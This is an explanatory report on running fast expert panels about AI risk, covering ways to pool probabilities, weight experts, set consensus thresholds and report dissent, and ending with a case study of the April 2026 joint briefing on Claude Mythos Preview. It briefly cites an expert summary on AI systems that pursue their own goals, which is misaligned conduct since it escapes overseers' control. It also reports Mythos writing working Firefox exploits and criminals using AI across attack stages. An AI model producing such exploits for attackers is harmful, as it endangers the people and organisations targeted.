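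Asking the experts how likely at least one such catastrophe is by September 2030, from any of the 24 causes, would have settled this and tested their other answers. An expert who finds 85% absurd but thinks the 18 risks are largely separate must have rated some of them too high. Few experts had any reason to notice the problem, because different experts rated different risks.

### What the interval around 21.5% measures

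The interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9 to 26.4%, shows how much the panel's average might have changed with a different set of similar experts. The researchers calculated it by bootstrapping, in which a computer repeatedly picks a new panel at random from the actual answers, allowing repeats, and works out its average. The interval covers the middle 95% of these averages. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the true risk lies in that range, because the calculation uses only the panellists' answers.

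About 120 experts could rate this risk. If they all did, an interval that wide implies a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points, which is more than the average. The experts disagreed widely, and the interval looks fairly narrow only because it shows the uncertainty in an average of about 120 answers.

If the team had surveyed 12,000 experts with the same range of opinions, a hundred times as many, the interval would have been a tenth as wide, at about 21.0 to 22.0%. The larger panel would know no more about AI than the original one, so if the original panel was too worried, the larger one would be just as wrong but look much more certain.

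Conformity also narrows the interval. If the feedback had persuaded every expert to write 21.5%, the interval would have shrunk to that single value. Intervals that narrow after each round of a Delphi study may therefore only show that its members copied one another.

### Faster versions

A typical three-round study takes three to four months, according to *Scalable Delphi* (2026), and the experts may charge several hundred dollars an hour. A panel responding to an AI announcement needs a quicker method. The table compares the options and gives rough estimates of how long the quicker ones take.

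| Version | Time | What the panel may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Three rounds | Three to four months | Members who drop out, and relevance |
| Two rounds over a weekend | Two or three days | Time to look things up |
| Real-time Delphi | Hours or days | Independent first answers |
| Live call with a shared spreadsheet | An afternoon | Anonymity |
| AI models in place of panellists | Hours | Disagreement, and anything nobody has written down |

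Dropping the third round probably does little harm. *BARD* notes that most changes of opinion come in the second round, and in one of Dalkey's experiments accuracy peaked in that round. *The future of blockchain-enabled tokenization in infrastructure investment and development* (2022), itself a two-round study, cites Woudenberg among those who found that a third round might not improve the results. Extra rounds also give members more chances to drop out.

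A panel recruited in advance could complete two rounds in a weekend. The organiser would send the questions on Friday evening, collect the answers by noon on Saturday, circulate the panel's figures and reasons that evening and close the second round at noon on Sunday. Members would have little time to check anything, so the organiser should include the past figures and any test results with the questions.

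In real-time Delphi, members see the group's current answer and can change their own at any time, instead of answering in rounds. Brown (1968), in *Delphi Process*, expected that experts would soon sit at consoles while a computer worked out the group's answer and sent it back to them. Websites now do roughly that, and *Impact of the Digital Transformation* (2019) used one such site. The first few people to respond influence everyone after them, but the software can avoid most of this by hiding the group's answer from each member until they have entered their own.

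A live session is even faster. *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* (2021) describes four rounds in which panellists fill in shared online spreadsheets during a conference call, and a facilitator reveals the vote totals and leads a discussion. This keeps the repeated rounds and the feedback, but panellists can hear who is arguing for what, so senior members regain much of their influence.

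*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) used a compromise called the IDEA protocol, in which experts make estimates alone, discuss them and can then revise them. A rapid panel that has time for an hour-long call should probably use this protocol, since it records everyone's independent estimate before the discussion. Members should also send their revised estimates privately.

### Letting AI do some of the work

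Between rounds, somebody has to read and condense all the comments, which can take days for a large panel. In *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025), AI does this for a small panel of senior experts. Saeri and colleagues also used AI summaries, and printed the experts' full comments underneath. According to one summary, about AI systems that pursue their own goals, "skepticism dominates" on whether pragmatic precautions would be enough, and some experts thought the whole risk implausible.

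Sackman warned that whoever runs a study can shift the panel's opinions by choosing which comments to feed back. A person or AI model that writes the summary has the same power. Members can also learn where the majority stands from a phrase such as "skepticism dominates", much as they do from a median. The full comments correct for the summary's influence only if members read them. The organiser can take a few minutes to ask the two or three members with the most unusual views whether the summary represents them fairly, which protects the opinions most easily lost.

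Some researchers have replaced the panellists as well, usually by telling a language model to answer as various kinds of expert. *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (2025) ran a whole study this way, without human supervision. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) thought simulated experts might replace or supplement human ones, because few people understand both AI and a given area of risk, and those who do are expensive.

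Simulated experts can give estimates close to those of real ones. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) had both estimate the probabilities in a model of ransomware attacks. The simulated panel's estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. But the simulated experts differed less from one another and were less consistent about how uncertain they were. The human experts' answers implied that risk rises steadily as AI can do harder tasks, while the simulated experts' answers implied a less regular pattern.

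The low spread is a warning sign. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, gave AI agents the same starting answers as the people in 100 groups that had discussed a logic puzzle. In the fairest comparisons, the AI groups reached full agreement 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the human groups. The AI groups' agreement did not indicate whether they were right. About a fifth of the people never posted in their discussions, whereas the agents almost always did.

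Thirty simulated experts that run on one model are also likely to share its mistakes, so their effective panel size may be close to one. Newer models may give better estimates, but matching human experts is a weak test when those experts may be wrong. *Scalable Delphi* proposes also checking simulated panels against quantities with known answers, such as scores on hacking benchmarks, and whether their estimates respond to relevant evidence.

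For now, the safest use of a simulated panel is to test the draft questions before the real panel meets. On Friday afternoon, the organiser can put them to 30 simulated experts and read their reasons. If half of the simulated experts have counted private clinics, the wording is unclear, and the organiser can fix it before the human experts start that weekend.

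## Combining the answers and reporting disagreement

After the last round, the organiser has several estimates, but the minister wants one. Suppose five experts put the chance that criminals will use a new model against hospitals this year at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 60%. The mean is 15.6%, the median is 5%, and the geometric mean of odds gives about 6.6%. If precautions are worth their cost whenever the chance is above 10%, a minister who sees the mean will pay for them, but one who sees either of the other figures won't.

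### Three ways to average

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, so 60% is 60/40, or 1.5. To get the geometric mean of odds, the organiser converts the five answers to odds (0.010, 0.020, 0.053, 0.111 and 1.5), multiplies them and takes the fifth root, which gives 0.071. Converting back to a probability gives 0.071/1.071, or 6.6%.

The three rules differ in how far one person can move the result.

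| Change to the five answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6% | 5% | 6.6% |
| The expert at 60% says 95% | 22.6% | 5% | 10.6% |
| The expert at 1% says 0.01% | 15.4% | 5% | 2.7% |

The arithmetic mean barely changes if an expert answers 0.01% instead of 1%, although the lower answer means the expert thinks the event a hundred times less likely. The geometric mean of odds reflects such differences better, which is the main argument for it in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024). However, a single careless 0% makes the whole panel's combined estimate zero.

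Which rule is right depends on why the experts disagree. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, work out when various rules give the correct probability for two sources. The mean is correct when the sources describe alternative situations, only one of which is real. In the example, the expert at 60% may have heard that a gang already has working attack code. If the report is true, the chance is 60%. If it is false, the chance is 4.5%, the average of the other four estimates. Someone who gives the report a one in five chance of being true gets 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 4.5% = 15.6%, which is the mean of all five estimates. A minister who thinks the report is probably true should use a much higher figure.

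The median limits the effect of extreme answers, which is useful when the organiser suspects that one comes from a misread question or a financial interest. But an expert who gives an extreme answer may know something the others don't, so the organiser should ask for their reasons before choosing the median.

The geometric mean of odds suits experts who have considered much the same evidence but weighed it differently. It has done slightly better than the other two rules on resolved Metaculus questions, but those questions rarely involve the very low probabilities where the rules differ most.

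None of these rules adds up separate pieces of evidence. Suppose attacks of some kind happen in 10% of years, and two analysts each find a different warning sign that raises their own estimate to 20%. All three rules give 20%. But if the signs are independent, someone who knew about both should be more worried than either analyst. Tammet and colleagues give the formula for this case. With *o*₁ and *o*₂ as the analysts' odds and π as the probability they both started from, the combined odds are

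*o*₁ × *o*₂ × (1 − π)/π = 0.25 × 0.25 × 9 = 0.56,

or a probability of 36%. Leaving out the last term counts the low starting point twice and gives 5.9%, which is lower than either analyst's estimate. Members of a rapid panel have mostly read the same announcement, so multiplying all their odds would count that announcement thirty times. It is safer to let the two analysts tell each other what they found and then answer again.

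Some forecasters use a shortcut called extremizing, which pushes the pooled figure further from 50% on the theory that each member holds only part of the evidence. Tammet and colleagues cite studies in which this improved scores in forecasting tournaments. But it is easier to find an adjustment that would have helped on past questions than to know whether it will help on the next one. Extremizing can also move the estimate for a rare event in the wrong direction. The two analysts' 20% should rise to 36%, but extremizing would lower it. A common setting for the adjustment would reduce the five experts' 6.6% to 1.9%.

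If one member expects 6 to 14 disrupted hospitals and another expects 40 to 60, averaging the two ends gives 23 to 37, which both members consider unlikely. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, report that in 18 of 33 professional expert studies, ranges averaged this way were so overconfident that a standard statistical test rejected them. The organiser should instead average the probabilities that members give to each possible number of hospitals, which produces a much wider range that reflects both members' estimates.

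When a question has several possible outcomes, the median forecasts may not add up to 100%. For example, if three members split 100% over three outcomes as 70/20/10, 10/70/20 and 20/10/70, the median for each outcome is 20% and the total is 60%. Bright Line Watch, a project in which political scientists assess American democracy, uses medians for single events in its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), but uses means for questions with several outcomes so that the figures add up to 100%.

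An organiser should choose the rule for combining answers before seeing any of them, because afterwards it is tempting to pick the one that gives the expected result. The statement can still include the figures that other rules give. If they fall on both sides of the level at which the minister would act, the minister needs to know that more than any average. The probabilities that Saeri and colleagues report for 24 AI risks are all means. Their experts disagreed so widely about dangerous capabilities that the median was probably well below the published 21.5%. They present their 10% line as only a descriptive reference level, but a reader who checks which risks are above it is still relying on the choice of the mean.

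### Weighting experts by their record on test questions

Every rule so far gives each expert equal weight. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known alternative, the Classical Model, which has five steps.

1. The organiser writes about ten test questions from the experts' own field. The experts don't know the answers, but the organiser does or soon will.
2. For each question, every expert gives a best estimate and a range that they think has a 90% chance of containing the answer.
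3. The organiser scores each expert's statistical accuracy, which is roughly the chance that somebody with well-judged ranges would do as badly by bad luck. Such a person would see at least two of ten answers fall outside their ranges 26% of the time. They would see seven or more fall outside about once in 110,000 tries.
4. The organiser scores how informative the ranges are. Someone who says "between 0 and 400 hospitals" every time will never be wrong, and will never be useful either.
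5. The organiser multiplies the two scores, drops experts whose accuracy is below a cut-off, and weights the rest in proportion to the product. The cut-off is the one that gives the combined panel the best score on the test questions.

Here is an invented case with three experts.

| Expert | Accuracy | Information | Product | Weight | Chance that 20 or more hospitals are disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
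| A | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 53% | 10% |
| B | 0.30 | 1.2 | 0.36 | 47% | 30% |
| C | 0.0001 | 2.5 | 0.00025 | 0 (dropped) | 80% |

The panel's answer is 40% with equal weights and about 19% with performance weights. C gave the most precise answers of the three, but they were nearly always wrong.

Many experts on real panels are like C. Colson and Cooke's *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* found that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate. The studies date from 2006 to 2015, were commissioned by clients such as the British government and the European Commission, and had 4 to 21 experts each. On average, the best expert's accuracy score was hundreds of thousands of times higher than the worst expert's.

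Performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies when Colson and Cooke scored both on the questions that had set the weights, but that test favors performance weights. The quantities the clients cared about were mostly never observed, so Colson and Cooke also set the weights with 80% of each study's test questions and scored both methods on the remaining 20%, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights still won in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about once in a thousand times if the two methods were equally good. But their average score was only 1.4 times that of equal weights on the held-back questions, compared with 3.4 times on the questions that had set the weights.

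On held-back questions, performance-weighted answers were about twice as informative as equally weighted ones, but their statistical accuracy was only 75% as high. Colson and Cooke consider that loss small next to the huge differences between individual experts. Still, the remaining advantage of performance weighting came from narrower ranges that were somewhat less trustworthy. An organiser of a rapid panel who worries mainly about overconfidence could reasonably prefer the wider ranges that equal weights produce.

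Critics have tried other tests. Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, left out one test question at a time, set the weights using the rest and predicted its answer. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng applied the approach to 28 studies and found a significant advantage, but found no significant difference when they extended the analysis to 40.

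Cooke replies that leaving out one question at a time is biased against performance weights, and his example is convincing. Two experts predict tosses of a coin, one giving heads an 80% chance and the other 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they have equal weight and their combined forecast is 50%, which is right. If one tail is left out, the expert who favours heads gets four times the other's weight, and the combined forecast gives the missing tail only a 32% chance. Leaving out any other toss has the same effect, so the method scores worse because of how it is tested.

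The forecast combination puzzle is a harder objection to answer. *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best of the best* explains that weights estimated from past data are noisy, so an unweighted average often does better. In Colson and Cooke's data, the weights stabilized only once they were based on about 70% of the test questions. With ten questions that means seven, and weights based on three hurried questions would be close to useless. In at least 12 of the 33 studies, the best set of weights also relied entirely on one expert. A minister may be uneasy to learn that the answer from a panel of 14 came from one person, however well that person did on the test.

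An organiser could probably write ten test questions on hospital security in the days after an AI announcement. The health ministry will have unpublished incident counts from last month, insurers know the size of recent claims, and testers may have unreleased scores for older models. The experts would have to answer on a call so that they can't look things up, which takes perhaps an hour. But these questions can only be about the past, because nobody yet knows what criminals will do with a capability that nobody had last week. An expert who is good at recalling claim sizes may be no better than others at predicting that. An organiser who already has a bank of questions can publish the result with both equal weights and weights based on test scores. Without a question bank, equal weights are the sensible choice.

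### Correcting a panel with a known bias

Performance weighting changes how much each expert's answer counts, while recalibration keeps the weights and adjusts the panel's combined answer using the record of similar panels. Little's *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events* recalibrated forecasts by Bright Line Watch's panel of political scientists. The panel had forecast 69 harmful events whose outcomes could later be checked, such as deadly violence over an election result, with an average of 254 forecasts per event. The experts gave these events an average chance of 45%, and 22% of them happened. In October 2024 the gap was wider, at 44% against 11%.

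Subtracting 23 points from every forecast would have been a bad correction, because the size of the error depended on the forecast. Of the 40 events to which the median expert gave less than a 50% chance, only one happened. Of the 16 with a median above 75%, 13 happened. Little therefore fitted a curve that converts a past median into the frequency with which such events occurred. On the curve, a median of 50% that the Senate's parliamentarian would be removed by June 2025 becomes 14%, and a median of 70% that President Trump would create a board to review generals becomes 41%. Forecasts that were already very high hardly change. (The parliamentarian kept her job.)

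The average squared error was 0.20 for individual experts' raw forecasts and 0.17 for the median. The adjustment reduced the median's error to 0.10, but that improvement is probably overstated, because the curve was fitted to and scored on the same 69 events, many of which came from the same few elections. When these experts were nearly sure that something bad would happen, it usually did (13 of 16 events), which is also a reason not to dismiss a pessimistic panel altogether.

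Bright Line Watch still uses the adjustment and plots the raw median beside the adjusted figure. In July 2026, 568 experts estimated how likely various events were and what would follow if each one happened. Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) adjusts only the first set of answers. The experts are probably too pessimistic in the second set as well, but there is no record of past conditional forecasts to base an adjustment on.

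Most AI panels are in that second position. Nobody has 69 forecasts of harm from AI whose outcomes are known, and the known bias in forecasts of benchmark scores may not apply to forecasts of harm. An organiser who runs a panel every few months can start a track record by asking each panel a few questions whose answers will be known soon.

### Choosing the threshold afterwards

Recommendations don't average well, so panels vote on them and report which ones reached consensus. In another invented example, the minister's panel votes on ten recommendations, and the shares in favour are 92, 88, 84, 79, 77, 74, 71, 68, 61 and 55%. Three recommendations reach consensus if the threshold is 80%, five if it is 75%, and seven if it is 70%. Published studies have used all three thresholds, so an organiser who sees the votes before setting the threshold can largely choose how united the panel looks.

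Less noticeable choices can also inflate agreement, such as counting neutral answers as agreement or leaving out people who didn't answer. If 16 of 20 voters agree on a panel of 30, agreement is 80% of the votes but 53% of the panel. Small panels can also reach a threshold by chance. If 70% of a whole field supports a recommendation, a random panel of 20 will still show at least 80% support about 24% of the time. Two or three of ten such recommendations are likely to pass an 80% threshold.

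Fixing the threshold in advance prevents the first trick, and requiring agreement to last helps reduce the effect of luck. Gattrell, Logullo and colleagues (2024), in *ACCORD (ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document)*, did both when they developed their checklist for reporting consensus studies in health research. Their Delphi panel voted on candidate items, with 58 people completing the first round and 51 the last. An item needed support from at least 80% of voters in two rounds, with at least 20 people voting and neutral votes counted in the total.

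One item shows why a second round is useful. It asked authors to report how patients and the public had taken part, and its support was 87.5% in the first round, 73.1% in the second and 76.0% in the third. The item failed under the study's published rule, but a team that stopped after one round would have announced consensus, as would a team that chose a 75% threshold after seeing the last vote.

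The steering committee then put the item back. Its 11 members, none of whom had voted on the panel, agreed unanimously that patient involvement was essential in many consensus studies. They judged from the comments that panellists had disagreed about the item's wording and about whether it applied to every topic. The people who write the final text can therefore override a voting threshold. But Gattrell and colleagues printed all three votes, the reasons on both sides and the decision to overrule the panel, so a reader who thinks the committee was wrong can ignore the item.

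### How joint drafting makes everyone agree

Panels that edit a text together usually change the wording until nobody objects, and they rarely vote. Suppose the minister's panel starts with "Hospitals should cut AI agents off from patient records by Friday", and 14 of the 30 members support it. A hospital manager points out that some wards now depend on the agents, so "cut off" becomes "limit access". A vendor's engineer says a deadline is arbitrary, so the editor deletes "by Friday". Someone else asks about hospitals that have already added safeguards, and the editor adds "where appropriate". The sentence now reads "Hospitals should consider limiting AI agents' access to sensitive data where appropriate", and all 30 members accept it.

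Each objection was reasonable, but the editor removed the disagreement by deleting the parts of the sentence that could be wrong. Nobody on the panel has changed their mind about Friday, and a hospital that does nothing can say it has followed the advice. The reader sees unanimous support from 30 experts and cannot tell that the panel was split almost evenly on the only question the hospital had.

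Some vague wording is justified, because 400 hospitals differ and a single instruction won't suit them all. To check whether a vague sentence hides disagreement, the editor can ask two members, separately, what a hospital would do differently on Monday if it followed the sentence. If their answers don't match, the panel has agreed only on the wording. The editor can then put a more specific version to a vote and print the result in a form a minister can use, such as "14 of 30 members would cut off access by Friday; 13 would first check which wards depend on the agents; 3 see no need".

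### Three statements on AI

Public statements on AI have handled this problem in different ways. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a 22-word sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Dan Hendrycks, who ran the center, told The New York Times that a long list of proposed measures would have diluted the message.

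The sentence was easy to sign because it was short. It gives no probability, date or policy, so people who put the risk at 0.1% and people who put it at 50% could both honestly sign it, as could people who wanted opposite laws. The signatures did establish that many leading figures took the subject seriously, which had been in doubt. Like any list of signatures, this one left out dissenters, such as Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and disagreed publicly.

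The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities came out of a conference in April 2025. More than 100 people, including some from American and Chinese institutions, took part and commented on a draft, which the organisers revised and published in May. The organisers got rivals to agree by limiting the document to what researchers should work on, grouped into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release. It doesn't cover how large the risks are or what governments should require. The document is more specific than the 2023 sentence, and a funder can use it. But it doesn't report votes, and opponents of an item lose very little by leaving it on a long list of research topics.

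The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, published its second full edition in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. Governments could comment on the text, but the independent experts had the final say. The report summarises evidence and recommends no policies. Its authors don't have to agree about everything, because the text can describe a dispute. For example, it says that economists disagree about the size of future effects on jobs. Some expect new jobs to replace the lost ones, while others think employment and wages could fall considerably.

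| | 2023 sentence | Singapore Consensus | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| What assent meant | Adding a name | Taking part and commenting on a draft | Contributing to or reviewing a long text |
| What it leaves out | Size of the risk, and remedies | Size of the risk, and regulation | Policy recommendations |
| Where dissent went | Off the list | Into edits | Into the text, without numbers |

The 2026 report handles dissent best of the three, and a rapid panel can use the same approach in a shorter report. However, its phrase "some experts" is too vague, since it could describe a 95 to 5 split or a 50 to 50 one. The lack of counts is understandable in a report that took a hundred people many months, but a panel of 30 can count how many members hold each view.

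### What a statement should print

ACCORD's final checklist has 35 items, 21 of them about methods. It was written for health research, and much of it is too detailed for a panel that has only a weekend, but an organiser can cover its most useful items in under a page. The table gives an example, with invented figures, for the chance that ransomware will disrupt 20 or more hospitals.

| What to print | Example |
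|---|---|
| Distribution of answers | Median 25%; middle half 12 to 40%; lowest 3%, highest 85% |
| Number of answers to each question | 27 of 30 answered; 3 chose "out of my expertise" |
| Threshold, and when it was set | 80% of those voting, fixed on Friday before the first round |
| Reasons of the minority | Four members below 10%: most hospitals replaced their weakest software in the autumn |
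| Date for review | 1 February 2027, or within a week of the first confirmed attack |

Authors who follow ACCORD report the number of panellists and the response rate at every step, and how they defined consensus and why. They also report what the panel changed or removed, when, and why. These changes are worth adding to the page whenever there is room. A reader who learns that on Sunday morning the panel removed the words "by Friday" knows much more about the advice than one who sees only the final wording.

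The checklist has no separate item for minority reasons or for a review date. In their guide to it, Logullo and colleagues do describe consensus meetings as recording why a group rejected an item, and a written record is just as useful when the group accepts an item over objections. Readers can then check the minority's reasons against events. If it turns out in January that most hospitals did not replace their software, the minister can see, without reconvening the panel, that the four low estimates are no longer supported. The idea of a review date comes from living guidelines, and the statement should also name the person who will call the panel back.

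On a small panel, a published reason for disagreeing can identify the member who gave it, particularly if only one member works for the police or a vendor. The organiser should show each dissenter the wording before publication and let them shorten it. If a dissenter withdraws a reason to avoid being recognised, the statement can still give the number of members who disagreed.

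## Checking a finished statement: the April 2026 briefing on AI-found software flaws

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and by the following Monday security chiefs could download about 30 pages of joint advice on how to respond. The advice did not include a distribution of opinions, a consensus threshold or a review date, so readers had to judge from the text how far to trust it. Some of it can now be checked against eight months of events.

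In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) called the general-purpose language model Mythos "strikingly capable" at computer security. They work for Anthropic, which started a programme named Project Glasswing to give selected software makers early access so that they could repair their products first. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit industry body, then published the briefing, *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"* (Evron, Mogull and Lee, 2026), with the SANS Institute, OWASP's generative AI project and [un]prompted, a group whose talks on AI security the briefing recommends.

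### A weekend's work

In *The Mythos CISO Briefing*, Rob T. Lee, head of research at SANS, gives a first-hand account of how the briefing came about. (A CISO, or chief information security officer, is in charge of an organisation's computer security.) On the Friday after the announcement, Gadi Evron, chief executive of the security company Knostic, asked Lee to help write something for release on Monday. The CSA had already held an emergency call for security chiefs and SANS was preparing a webcast, but Lee thought nobody was coordinating. Over three nights, Evron, Lee and Rich Mogull, the CSA's chief analyst, put the document together. The contributing authors included Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cyber agency CISA, the security writer Bruce Schneier and Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the National Security Agency. According to Lee, they agreed to take part "within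 hours".

More than 60 people contributed, and more than 250 security chiefs edited the text live. The SANS Institute listed reviewers from a dozen companies, including Netflix and Wells Fargo, and mentioned more than 40 other organisations. Nobody has published how many of the security chiefs changed a sentence, unsuccessfully objected to one, or read only the part they knew about.

Lee describes some of the editing. Lee pushed hardest to present each risk as a faster version of an old one, and repeatedly struck out the word "unprecedented". Late in the process, the team noticed that its list of risks included outdated risk models but its list of actions offered no remedy, so it added an action on updating them. The order of the 11 recommended actions "generated significant argument". These details suggest that people argued over the text and that the argument improved it. But the briefing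 leaves out what the argument over the order was about, which is what a security chief with money for only three of the actions most needs to know.

Because contributors edited live, they also saw one another's views before recording their own. Most of what they knew about Mythos came from one company, so their views on the danger were probably equivalent to far fewer than 250 independent opinions. They could judge the advice much better, since they knew from experience how long a large company takes to install a patch.

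### From the draft to version 1.0

The Cloud Security Alliance's *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"* (2026), version 1.0 of the briefing, came out on 1 May. Lee had quoted several lines of the April draft, so some of the wording in the two versions can be compared.

In April, Lee was quoted as saying that AI was accelerating the "volume of vulnerabilities" that security teams must deal with. In May this became the "frequency of vulnerability reports", which is easier to defend because some reports describe flaws that don't exist. The risk that defenders use too little AI also moved up from fifth place to second, and the introduction gained three pieces of evidence. Mozilla had used Mythos to find 271 flaws in its Firefox browser, a start-up had released a site that uses public AI models to turn published flaws into attacks, and Linux developers were removing old code that AI might find flaws in.

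The writers added examples to the forecasts but no probabilities. They cited the release of ChatGPT 5.5 and new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as evidence that similar capabilities were spreading. They were also inconsistent about their certainty. They wrote in the summary for security chiefs that many risk assessments "may be outdated", but in the introduction that many assumptions about AI "are outdated". The lists of risks and actions were both still labelled "draft".

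Neither appendix describes a method, a vote or a disagreement. Appendix A is a history of AI in security since 2016, and Appendix B explains the codes in the list of risks. The most important qualification in the document is in Appendix A. Attackers had become much quicker to exploit flaws, but the damage had not yet risen in proportion, and many of the worst recent incidents came from stolen passwords, deceived staff or compromised suppliers. This belonged on the first page, because a reader preparing for a board meeting would probably stop long before the appendix.

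### Where the facts came from

The briefing's most striking result comes from Anthropic's test of Mythos on the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. Mythos wrote a working exploit, which is code that uses a flaw to take control of a program, in 181 of 250 attempts (72%). It made five attempts for each of 50 types of crash that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found. The briefing reports two successes for Opus 4.6 "under the same conditions", but Opus had those successes in several hundred earlier and less controlled attempts. This difference in conditions can hardly explain so large a gap. For a security chief, it matters more that the test left out the sandbox and other layers of defence that protect Firefox users, and that Mozilla had already fixed the flaws in a later version.

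The briefing also repeats Anthropic's claim that Mythos found thousands of critical flaws in every major operating system and browser. Outsiders could hardly count flaws that software makers had yet to fix and disclose. The Mozilla result was an early outside check. According to version 1.0, only three of the 271 flaws warranted an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. A software maker can put several flaws under one entry, so the other 268 weren't necessarily trivial, but the low count is a good reason not to read "thousands" as thousands of ways into a company.

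Kudelski Security, a security firm, criticised the research behind the announcement on two other grounds. One was the false-positive rate, which determines how much work people must do to sort real flaws from imaginary ones. The other was that Anthropic had not compared its method with tools already on the market. Kudelski gave the example of someone spending $10,000 on AI to find a common type of database flaw that the scanning tool Semgrep would have found for almost nothing.

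Some of the evidence did not depend on Anthropic. Linux maintainers saw reports of flaws climb from two to ten a week. Most of the early reports described flaws that AI had made up, but by the time of the briefing all of them were real. The curl project, which maintains widely used software for transferring data, had stopped paying for reports because it was swamped with false ones. It then began to receive good ones. Neither group had anything to sell, and both had complained about AI reports before, so their change of mind is more convincing than the figure of 181.

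Anthropic has also studied 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Together, the account holders had used AI for all 14 stages of an attack in a standard classification, from scouting a target to causing damage. Anthropic chose accounts with enough detail to classify, so the study can't show how common each use was. But it supports Lee's claim that Mythos accelerated something already under way.

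The claims became stronger as other people repeated them. Joyce (2026), in *Getting "Mythos Ready" with your Defenses*, compared a percentage for Mythos (a "72% success rate") with a count for the earlier model ("twice"). The briefing said that old assumptions about attacks "may no longer hold", but Joyce called them outdated. The briefing also said that security teams would "likely be overwhelmed", while an article in SecurityWeek, a trade publication, said the only thing "we know for certain" was that current defences would not cope. Anyone who receives a rapid statement through the press should find the original wording before acting.

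### The writers' interests

Evron, the lead author, runs Knostic, and Sounil Yu, Knostic's chief technology officer, is a contributing author. The briefing's first recommendation is to use AI agents to look for flaws in your own code. It lists Claude Code Security from Anthropic and Codex Security from OpenAI as commercial options. The open-source options include Knostic's OpenAnt, a framework called raptor that works with Anthropic's Claude Code, and material from the security firm Trail of Bits. The briefing also recommends talks by an Anthropic researcher, the head of Trail of Bits and security chiefs at Google, one of whom is a contributing author.

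Because OpenAnt is open source, recommending it doesn't directly sell anything. The second and third actions are closer to Knostic's business. They tell organisations to require security staff to use AI agents, and then to protect those agents, including from add-ons the agents install. Evron's *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"*, a post on Knostic's website about the briefing, ends by inviting readers to see how Knostic protects agents and controls the risks from such add-ons. The publishers, SANS and the CSA, also had an interest because both sell training. The SANS press release promoted their forthcoming events, though several were free.

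None of this shows that anyone skewed the advice. AI agents bring new risks, and people who work on them every day will know both the risks and the tools. Medical research has linked such ties to more favourable recommendations on average, but it can't show whether they affected any particular document.

The CSA's page for the briefing lists job titles beside the names, so the link between Evron and Knostic was public. According to the page, all listed authors and reviewers represent only themselves, not their employers, and the subject is "not about one model, one vendor, or one announcement". The document is free, and anyone may share it for non-commercial purposes. Evron told SANS that the team worked in three days because security chiefs needed the briefing now, "not when it was perfect".

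The statement that people speak for themselves is useful because it makes clear that Netflix and Google did not endorse the text. But people who speak privately still draw a salary, so their interests remain. The page has no separate statement of financial interests, which would have been quick to collect. There is also a legal disclaimer that the materials "may not be relied upon for any purpose", which is probably standard wording but fits poorly with a plan meant for use on Monday morning.

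### Eight months of evidence

The plainest forecast did best. The writers told security teams to prepare for a possible flood of patches once Glasswing's members began to fix the flaws Mythos had found. On 3 November, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand in October. The figures came from Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks using the flaws.

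Three weeks later, on 24 November, the NCSC did report a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Criminals were combining free attack tools, designed for testing a company's own defences, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more thorough than human ones. The FBI had warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using one of the tools, Artex, which was reportedly also used in an October break-in at the European Commission. In Japan, the privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring (Nippon.com 2026, *Double Trouble*), though nobody knows how many of them involved AI.

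**Novelty.** The briefing's executive summary predicts a dramatic increase in "complex, novel attacks". According to Martin, the NCSC saw attackers exploit only familiar weaknesses, and judged that the tools gave them nothing a typical criminal couldn't already obtain. So the briefing was right about the number of attacks and, up to late November, wrong about their kind. However, the NCSC can describe only the attacks that somebody noticed. It pointed out that the current tools are noisy and easy to detect, so an attacker who quietly used a previously unknown flaw would be much less likely to appear in its figures. The briefing also gave no date, so its prediction of novel attacks could still prove right.

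In early December the NCSC's own *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability* (2026) used language close to the briefing's. This is compatible with the NCSC's November finding, because what the best models can do is a separate question from what criminals are doing with the models they have. The briefing went too quickly from the first to the second.

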